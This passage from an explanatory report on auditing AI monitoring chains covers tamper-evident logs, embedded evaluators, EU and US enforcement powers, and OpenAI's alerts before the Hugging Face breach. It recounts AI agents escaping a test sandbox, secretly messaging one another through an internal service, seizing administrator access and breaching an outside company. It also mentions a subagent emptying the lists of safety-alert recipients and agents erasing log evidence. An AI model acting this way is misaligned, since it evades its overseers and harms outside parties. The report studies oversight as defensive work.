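The 120 matches don't prove that the verdicts caused the terminations, because both could have a common cause. An agent that copies an entire database may attract a severe verdict and also exceed its memory limit, at which point the scheduler ends the session regardless of the verdict. The scheduler's log should therefore record which account ordered each termination. If the memory limiter ordered 40 of the 120, the auditor should attribute only 80 to the chain. The auditor should also subtract any termination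 that came after the time limit. Coincidence is a less plausible explanation. If the company ran 50,000 sessions and the scheduler terminated only 30 of those without a severe verdict, the usual termination rate is 0.06%, and chance would produce about 0.1 matches.

The 30 terminations without a logged verdict could be crashes, or a monitor with its own access to the scheduler could have ordered them. If engineers ordered 12 of them after finding real violations, the chain missed at least 12 violations, but this doesn't establish its miss rate. The worst finding would be if the scheduler's records listed the session judge as the source of, say, four of them. The judge must have issued those four verdicts, so either the logging is faulty or someone deleted entries.

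Reconciling the two logs is less reliable if an administrator or agent can write to both, because they can make the logs agree. A record from outside the company, such as the cloud provider's bill, helps. If the scheduler logged a termination at 02:14 and the provider charged for the machine until 05:00, something probably kept running. The auditor should also compare the clocks before matching entries, because a difference of three minutes can make a termination seem to come before the verdict that caused it.

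### How a tamper-evident log works

Somebody could also edit a log before the auditor sees it. The usual protection relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find other data with the same hash.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it. The program computes the hash of entry n as

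hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function, so every hash depends on all the entries up to that point. Real hashes are typically 64 characters long. With hashes shortened to four characters, three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, session 481, violation | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:11, alert sent to duty officer | 7c1e | b904 |
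| 3 | 02:41, no answer | b904 | 3fa2 |

Every hour, the company sends the latest hash to an outside party, which records when it arrived. The hash sent at 03:00 is 3fa2.

Suppose somebody later changes entry 1 to "no violation". Its hash will no longer match the 7c1e in entry 2. They can hide the mismatch by recomputing all the later hashes, which takes a computer moments, but the last hash will no longer be 3fa2. An auditor who recomputes the hashes from the log and compares the last one with the outside copy will know that somebody changed, removed, inserted or reordered an entry. If the 02:00 copy still matches and the 03:00 copy doesn't, the earliest alteration is in the part of the log between those times.

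The outside copy is essential because without it, anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and leave no inconsistencies. Even with hourly copies, the newest entries can be changed for up to an hour, so an agent that breaks in at 02:10 has until the 03:00 copy to erase the evidence. More frequent copies shorten this period and require few resources. The copies reveal almost nothing about the entries, so a company can send them to a regulator or even a competitor.

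A matching hash proves that nobody altered the entries after the outside party received its copy, but not that the entries were true or complete. If a judge wrongly wrote "no violation", the log preserves the mistake. An event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the hashes. When an OpenAI subagent emptied the lists of people who should have received safety alerts, a tamper-evident log would only have preserved findings that nobody read.

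Omissions are easier to notice if the monitor writes an entry every minute, even when there is nothing to report, because an outage then shows up as missing minutes. The auditor can also look for omissions by comparing the sessions in the monitor's log with the scheduler's list of all sessions.

### Whether a person could have stopped the action

After an incident, a court or regulator may ask a question that even a complete and unaltered log can't answer. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out when a record can answer such a question. It covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left the company, and excludes broader judgements, such as whether a system is fair. A record answers a question if some procedure can recover the true answer from what the record contains.

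Under his criterion, the record must type the events, meaning it must connect them to the categories the legal question uses, such as "protected data" or "person with authority". It must also preserve the relation the answer depends on, such as whether one event came from another or whether a permission was valid at the time.

An outsider needs to check, among other things, whether a human was able to intervene. Suppose the log for session 481 shows that the agent requested an upload at 02:14, that the software permitted it, and that the upload ran from 02:15 to 02:31. The duty officer might have received an alert at 02:16 and had permission to revoke the agent's keys, or her permission might have expired a week earlier. A person could have stopped the upload only in the first case, but the log is the same in both. The outsider therefore can't determine from this log whether anyone could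 have intervened, even if it is stored in tamper-evident form.

Janssen's minimal addition is the state of authority and the intervention window, which is the time in which a person could still have acted. For session 481, the records would have to show:

- which part of the upload contained customer records, and when it left the company
- who was on duty, and that this account belonged to a person and not to the triage model
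- whether the account could revoke the keys at that moment
- when the alert arrived, and how long a stop takes to work.

If a stop takes 35 seconds and the customer records left at 02:28, the officer had more than 11 minutes to decide. If the records left 20 seconds after the alert, nobody could have stopped them. The company also has to keep dated copies of its permission list, because today's list can't show what the officer was allowed to do in July.

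One objection is that the criterion is close to a truism, since a record can't supply facts it doesn't contain. Investigators also rarely depend on one log, and can combine it with a shift rota and old permission lists. Janssen accepts records that carry the information in an equivalent form, and he concedes that his criterion may be trivial if the records companies already keep contain what it requires. He plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases, with richer records for each successive panel. If the panel with bare logs answers questions about relations as well as the panel with the richest records, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. His July 2026 report has no results yet.

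The criterion is useful for checking a company that has not yet had an incident, even if it is a truism. The auditor can write down the question, pick an ordinary session from last month, and see whether anyone can answer the question from the records. Janssen applies the same reasoning to the EU's AI Act, arguing that a log can meet the letter of the Act's logging duty and still fail to show that human oversight was possible.

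Even if the records meet the criterion, somebody may have labelled events falsely or left some out. The auditor also needs the response rates from planted alerts to estimate how likely the officer was to act, since the records can show only that she could have.

### How much access the auditor has

An outsider's conclusions depend on what the company lets them examine:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
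|---|---|---|
| Published claims | Whether the company's figures are consistent with each other | Whether they are true |
| Supplied logs | Matches between logs, hashes and delays | Whether the company left anything out |
| Direct queries | Random samples that the auditor draws, and current permissions | Systems that nobody has mentioned to the auditor |
| Working inside the company | Live planted cases, conversations with staff, and unlisted systems | What the auditor may publish |

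Logs that the company supplies are stronger evidence if it registered their hashes before it knew which days the auditor would ask for. It then can't alter the logs for those days without the auditor noticing.

METR could choose its questions when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but it depended on Anthropic for the answers and documents. For a 2025 review, it received existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

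Testing a finished model from outside reveals little about a chain of monitors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover all deployments and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such evaluators examine internal agents' monitoring, permissions and security controls, as well as the models' alignment, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

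Even an evaluator with full access may test only detection, while anchoring also requires enforcement. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposes six claims for Apollo's evaluators to test, including that monitors cover all internal uses and would detect a rogue deployment. It explicitly excludes sandboxes and blocking, so confirming the claims would not show whether anybody could stop a rogue agent. To test that as well, the evaluator would need access to the scheduler's log and the credential service.

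### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

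Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. It said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

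The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The lowest of its three tiers, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, covers narrow investigations that evaluators can publish only with the company's approval. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also an evaluator. Anthropic announced that partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

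METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason would hardly apply to an audit of monitors, because a rival could not learn how to train a model from the number of severe verdicts that led to a stop. Evaluators could reasonably insist on publishing such counts, although a list of the violations that the monitors miss could help an attacker.

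OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

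The terms for Transluce, a non-profit research lab, are the most detailed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected evaluations, starting in early December, so Transluce's findings can't appear before 2027 unless it reports early. OpenAI decides on any request for more access and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, so readers will know where the evaluators could not look.

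Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI responded that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

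In an audit of anchoring, these limits matter most when assessors need to determine who actually had authority to stop a run. Suppose a duty officer tells an assessor that her manager forbids her to halt training runs. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. A scheduler log showing that every attempt to halt a training run ended in a restart could provide independent evidence, but staff would be most likely to discuss the reason on Slack.

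Of the planned work, METR's comes closest to such an audit. In one assessment, METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, with access to the run's monitoring records. METR would also retest OpenAI's monitors, but Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its agreement to this is only preliminary.

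## Who outside the company can compel a stop

An evaluator working inside an AI company may discover that managers restart every run the duty officer halts. The evaluator can report this, as far as the terms of access allow, but only someone with power over the company can halt the next run.

### Five questions about the final link

A chain of monitors can end in the company's own decision, a promise it has made to others, or an outsider's power to compel it to stop. OpenAI's pauses of training in 2026 were decisions, and the managers who made them could have reversed them the next day. Breaking a promise is embarrassing, and also expensive if a contract or statute penalises it. But only an outside power can still force a stop once management has concluded that stopping isn't worth it.

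An auditor can ask the same questions about each way of stopping the agents: who decides, on what evidence, what they can order, how fast they can act, and whether anyone has ever done it. At the hypothetical company with overnight coding agents, the duty officer decides after reading the logs, can revoke a session's keys within minutes, and has done so many times. Suppose a customer's contract also allows the customer to cut the agents off from its servers after a break-in. The company can't overrule the customer, but the customer knows only what the company tells it, can protect only its own servers, would need days to act, and has never tried.

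Government powers to compel a stop tend to share two weaknesses. Officials are hard to overrule because they are outside the company, but that also means they learn of violations late. And they depend on the company's own controls to carry out their orders, because they have no access to its job scheduler. If a planted case shows that the company's stop doesn't work, a legal order to use it won't work either.

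### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a link to enforcement. The maker of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

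Those people work for the company that uses the system, so Article 14 by itself requires only an internal decision-maker. Outside the company, authorities can order the maker of a system that doesn't comply to correct, withdraw or recall it. EU member states and the European Commission share enforcement, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises those whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

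None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even then, the high-risk category will mostly cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and will usually exclude an agent that writes code inside an AI company.

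How closely people would have to watch an agent is also unsettled. Sirkkavaara (2026) argues in *Article 14 at runtime* that a company needs evidence of oversight for each consequential action, and that a log nobody reads can't satisfy Article 14. He develops a tool that produces such evidence. In a reply on the same forum, Remy Wehrung objects that a company should first have to justify giving an agent permission to read, export and delete data all at once. The two demands are compatible, but neither is an official interpretation.

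### What the Commission can demand from developers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. Under Article 55, developers whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a code of practice that sets firmer deadlines, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

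The Act defines a serious incident by harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a monitor correctly flags an agent's failed attempt to break out, the company probably doesn't have to report it. The AI Office would then hear about the attempts a chain missed but not the ones it stopped, so officials would find it hard to tell a company with few attempts from one with many.

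Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had powers to enforce these rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes an escalating series of information requests, evaluations and corrective measures, with fines behind them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines and adds urgent interim measures:

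| Power | What the Commission can require | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Documents and answers | A stated purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | Access to the model, including its weights if appropriate | Insufficient information, or a warning from the Act's scientific panel |
| Corrective measures | Compliance, steps to reduce risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | A breach or a serious systemic risk |
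| Interim measures | For example, keeping a model off the market | Urgent risk of serious damage, and initial evidence of a breach |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A finding of intent or negligence, after the company has had at least 21 days to reply |

The evaluation power is stronger than anything the companies have granted voluntarily. The Commission may demand every level of access that employees have, and may require the company to switch off logging that would track the evaluators. The company can't veto the Commission's experts, although it may object that they lack independence or expertise. An evaluator with such access could plant test cases without the monitoring team noticing. However, the power applies to models, and a company might dispute that it extends to the monitors around them.

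The Commission's power to order a stop is less clear. Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't end a training run in the company's data centre. The Commission could argue that halting the run is a step to reduce risk. It could also rely on its interim powers, since keeping a model off the market is only one example of what it may order under them. Nobody has tested either argument.

A fine works by making disobedience expensive. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling, 3% of turnover, for breaking the rules, refusing information, refusing access and ignoring a corrective measure. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access, which isn't in that text.) For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If stopping a run would cost the company €100 million, refusing to stop is still, in Hurwicz's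 terms, the more attractive move, though illegal, unless the company thinks the chance of a maximum fine is above one in six.

Fines are also slow. The Commission has five years to impose one, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company has 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. An agent that acts every ten seconds completes more than 180,000 actions in that time, so interim measures are the only part of this procedure that could matter while a violation is under way.

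### Whether the law reaches models used only inside the company

All of these powers depend on the Act applying, but many chains of monitors watch unreleased models, which it may not cover. OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that Europe's duty to report incidents may not cover the breach. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, say the rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

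*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Article 2 of the Act covers AI systems that a company markets or puts into service, but mentions general-purpose models only where the company places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before release.

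Pistillo's main reply relies on the difference between a model and a system. A company that wants a model to do useful work in-house gives it tools, permissions and access to data, which makes it part of an AI system. If the company then uses that system for its own work, it has arguably put the system into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though no customer had access.

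He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's narrow in-house systems but not its most capable models, which could do more damage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

The reply has three weaknesses. A recital can guide the interpretation of a rule but can't replace one. Putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if that use is in the EU, so a model that runs only in an American data centre may fall outside the Act unless people in the EU use its output. And Pistillo's argument fits an agent that writes software for the company's engineers much better than one that is taking a test. The same chain may watch both agents on the same night, so a verdict on the first might fall under the Act while an identical verdict on the second does not.

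The Commission takes a position in between. One official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This gives the Commission authority over the worst incidents, but it also seems to mean that a duty to prevent escapes would begin only after an escape. The Commission could avoid this problem by relying on Article 55's duty to assess risks from development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

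That may well be the Commission's best argument, but the company could answer that Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition. Until a court decides, an auditor should record the EU's power over internal runs as unproven.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August, less than a month after its powers began. They covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission.

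On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still didn't know how many had occurred or which were in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In that case a legal duty to report can't help much, because the regulator's knowledge is limited by what the company's monitors cover.

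The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 134 days after the Hugging Face breach ended. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It had imposed no fine, and there was no public sign of an order to restrict or stop a model.

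The breach also happened about three weeks before the enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine for the breach itself, but perhaps not a fine for failing to reduce the same risk afterwards.

Four months isn't slow for a regulator with new powers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. But the AI Office has few people for the task. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the news agency AFP later put the total staff at around 125. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. A power that officials are reluctant to use may still deter a company, but an auditor can't give it as much weight as one that has been used before.

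### What American state officials can do

The newer state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

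Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent annual audits from 2028. These could tie the monitoring chain much more closely to the facts if auditors use blind labels and planted cases. But a company fulfills a duty to be audited even if the results are terrible. Unless a separate clause attaches a consequence to the results, an official can more easily punish a company for skipping an audit than for doing badly in one. Annual audits are also far too infrequent to stop a particular run, though they could reveal that nobody at the company ever stops one.

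Two California bills concern those who check AI developers. SB 813 would have protected developers from certain lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the bill failed this session, although a September report described it as signed. Under such a scheme, a developer with an adverse finding would presumably lose this protection and could then lose a lawsuit, but no official would gain the power to halt its model. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. An official could use it against a dishonest auditor, but it would give nobody power over the company whose system failed.

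California's SB 53, already in force, may be more useful for a chain of monitors. Pistillo notes that it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, which avoids much of the European dispute. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a company breaks its own published safety framework. If that framework commits the company to stopping a run after a certain verdict, ignoring the verdict violates state law. This lets an outsider enforce the company's promise, but the company decides what to promise and so has a reason to keep the wording vague.

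States can also use general powers that aren't specific to AI. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the breach, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. A subpoena produces evidence months later. The fastest way for an outsider to compel a stop in the United States is probably a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or so. But someone has to learn of the violation while it is still happening and ask for the order.

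### The White House accord and Anthropic's pause pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. If the auditor finds a problem, it can tell the board committee, and the company decides what to do.

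The case for an agreement like this is that it can start at once, while Congress might take years to pass a similar law, and that rivals accept the same duties together, so none is disadvantaged by going first. Critics can reply that a voluntary agreement matters least for the companies most likely to ignore an auditor. Both points seem right. The accord could create auditors and committees that a later law uses, but at present it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop anything.

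A company can change a promise that becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did. Its safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe, with the least careful companies setting the pace.

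Critics objected that the pledge was valuable because it would apply under competitive pressure, when a company most wants to continue. A pledge that lapses whenever a rival is close will rarely apply in a close race. Anthropic's argument is still serious, and a single company may be right not to stop alone. But it supports having an authority that can stop all the competitors at once, and it gives outsiders no reason to rely on any one company's promise.

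The revision changed less for an auditor than the dispute suggests. Anthropic still decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, as it did before February. No outsider could have forced it to keep the old pledge or stopped it from writing the new one. An auditor who finds a pause pledge in a company's policy should therefore look up who can amend the policy and how much notice they must give.

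### Whether developers should choose their own referees

Much of the American debate is about letting private bodies do the checking. Gillian Hadfield calls the idea regulatory markets. In these markets, the government sets the safety outcomes, licenses private regulators and holds them accountable, and AI developers have to pay the regulators for oversight. Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned that version into model legislation.

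Supporters of private verifiers say officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance can't keep up. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and can update their standards quickly, and that competition should improve those standards. This is plausible for chains of monitors, because a legislature could hardly specify how to stage a convincing break-in, and any instructions it wrote would be out of date within months.

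The objection is that developers would usually select and pay their verifiers, so competition would reward leniency at least as much as skill. Suppose a verifier has five clients that pay equally. If one fails verification and leaves, the verifier loses a fifth of its income, and the other four clients learn that it is strict.

There is evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment contributed.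 But it suggests that governments can keep private auditors without letting companies pick them.

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money. An insurer could also force a stop of sorts if it can withdraw cover and the company may not operate without it. However, insurers may be poor judges of very rare disasters, and an insurer loses no more from a disaster that exceeds its capital than from one that just exhausts it. Insurers would have better reasons to care about ordinary break-ins, and planted cases could give them useful numbers on those.

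The proposals differ in what follows a bad result. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Reporting to an overseer matters more here than a certificate, because someone outside the company then learns of the finding even if the company objects. An auditor should still ask what the overseer can order.

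### From a monitor's verdict to an outside order

None of these outside powers starts automatically when a monitor reports a violation. In the EU, the verdict first has to reach the duty officer, who has to believe it. Someone on the company's legal or safety staff then decides whether the event was a serious incident and, if it was, sends a report. Officials at the AI Office read it, ask questions and may eventually propose an order. New York's 72-hour period likewise begins only once the company has determined that an incident occurred, so it doesn't begin if nobody reads the monitor's verdict.

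The people who can interrupt this path therefore work for the company, unless someone bypasses them. A victim may notice the attack, an employee may contact the regulator, or an outside auditor may have a duty to report. In the EU, the AI Act's scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation by warning the AI Office. These routes are valuable because the company can't easily block them, but all except the victim's are unlikely to work within hours.

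The European Commission's procedural rules already provide for companies to share information with it in real time or close to it, so certain verdicts could in principle go to the AI Office at the same time as to the duty officer. Sending every alert would be useless, because reading one week's alerts from the earlier example company would take 40 safety staff about a quarter of their working week. A better feed would contain only the violations that an outside record confirms and the cases where somebody at the company restarted a run that a monitor had stopped.

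Until such a feed exists, an auditor can test the path up to the point where a report would leave the company. The auditor plants a violation that would count as a serious incident if it were real, lets the staff handle it as usual, and intercepts any report before it goes out. The auditor then records how long the report took, who had to approve it, and whether anyone decided not to write one.

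## A worked audit: OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has published enough detail for outsiders to trace most of the alerts it received before the Hugging Face breach to what staff did next. The main source is its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which it released on 26 August with a timeline in UTC. The alerts concerned real violations, so staff can't have mistaken them for a test. But the account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check it against the original logs.

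During the breach, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with one another, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They used that service to post messages to one another and reach the internet.

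### The sequence of signals

Around 26 May, while models were still in training, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about a port sweep, which is a search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

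Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. After an alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

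The breach of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they connected the activity to the breach, began wider containment and blocked the evaluation entirely.

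| Date | Signal | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw disallowed internet access | People noticed the violation | Interpretation: the leaders handling the July incident did not grasp what the message board meant |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | Coverage, and tracing the alert to its cause | Interpretation, and possibly authority to stop |
| 5 July | Alert after the outage | Authority, and the stop itself | Scope of the stop |
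| 8 to 13 July | None reported | Nothing | Coverage |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Coverage and authority | Speed, and at first the scope |

These alerts came from ordinary security tools, not from an AI judge. OpenAI used language models to monitor the reasoning of many other agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations in the incident. The chain of AI monitors therefore failed for lack of coverage, before it could return a verdict.

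### Why the June alert was not a failure of detection

Agents first obtained administrator access at 20:15 on 26 June, and the alert came the next day. Responders then identified the right evaluation and the right service, but the agents kept their access for another eight days. In the earlier multiplication of rates, every stage up to the confirmed alert worked, but the rate for the next stage, acting in time, was zero. The product would have been zero even with a perfect judge.

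Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI did fail to act on the June warnings, but it didn't miss them.

OpenAI hasn't explained the advice to let the evaluation continue. The most sympathetic explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a port sweep may have looked like normal test activity, and staff couldn't stop every test that showed signs of hacking. But the responders had also found agents using a shared service to move through the network, which went beyond attacking an assigned target. Tracing the activity to an evaluation didn't establish that it was allowed.

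The on-call staff may also have lacked the authority to stop the run. OpenAI writes only that they "advised", and its remedies include clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The published record fails Janssen's test for this question because it doesn't show who received the advice or what permissions anyone on duty had. An auditor would need the permission list for 27 June and interviews with the people on call. METR says the access outside investigators need includes staff interviews, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

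Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations that OpenAI launched in July, and they got out through a different weakness. The model behind most of the attack had also been in training while an earlier message board existed, so it might have built another one anyway. Stopping the run in June would probably have prevented the breach only if it had led somebody to ask why agents could reach each other at all. It would at least have cut short the administrator access.

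### The stop that was too narrow

The response on 5 July shows that staff could take a compromised service offline within a day, but they were partly lucky to discover the compromise. The agents had held administrator access for nine days, and the discovery followed an outage that the agents had caused. Agents that put less load on Artifactory might have kept their access for longer.

The stop covered the service, the credentials and the weaknesses that responders knew about, but not the model or its tendency to look for a way out. The repair seems to have worked for the routes it addressed, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. OpenAI lists no alert for those attempts, although they were also a warning that something was still trying to get out a day before cyber evaluations resumed.

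Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. That may be part of the reason the stop was narrow. The leaders treated the incident as a break-in to one service and repaired that service.

A proper test before the restart would have checked whether agents could reach the internet or each other by any route, instead of whether the old route still worked. OpenAI has not published who approved the restart or what evidence they had.

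### The breach and the five and a half hours on 19 July

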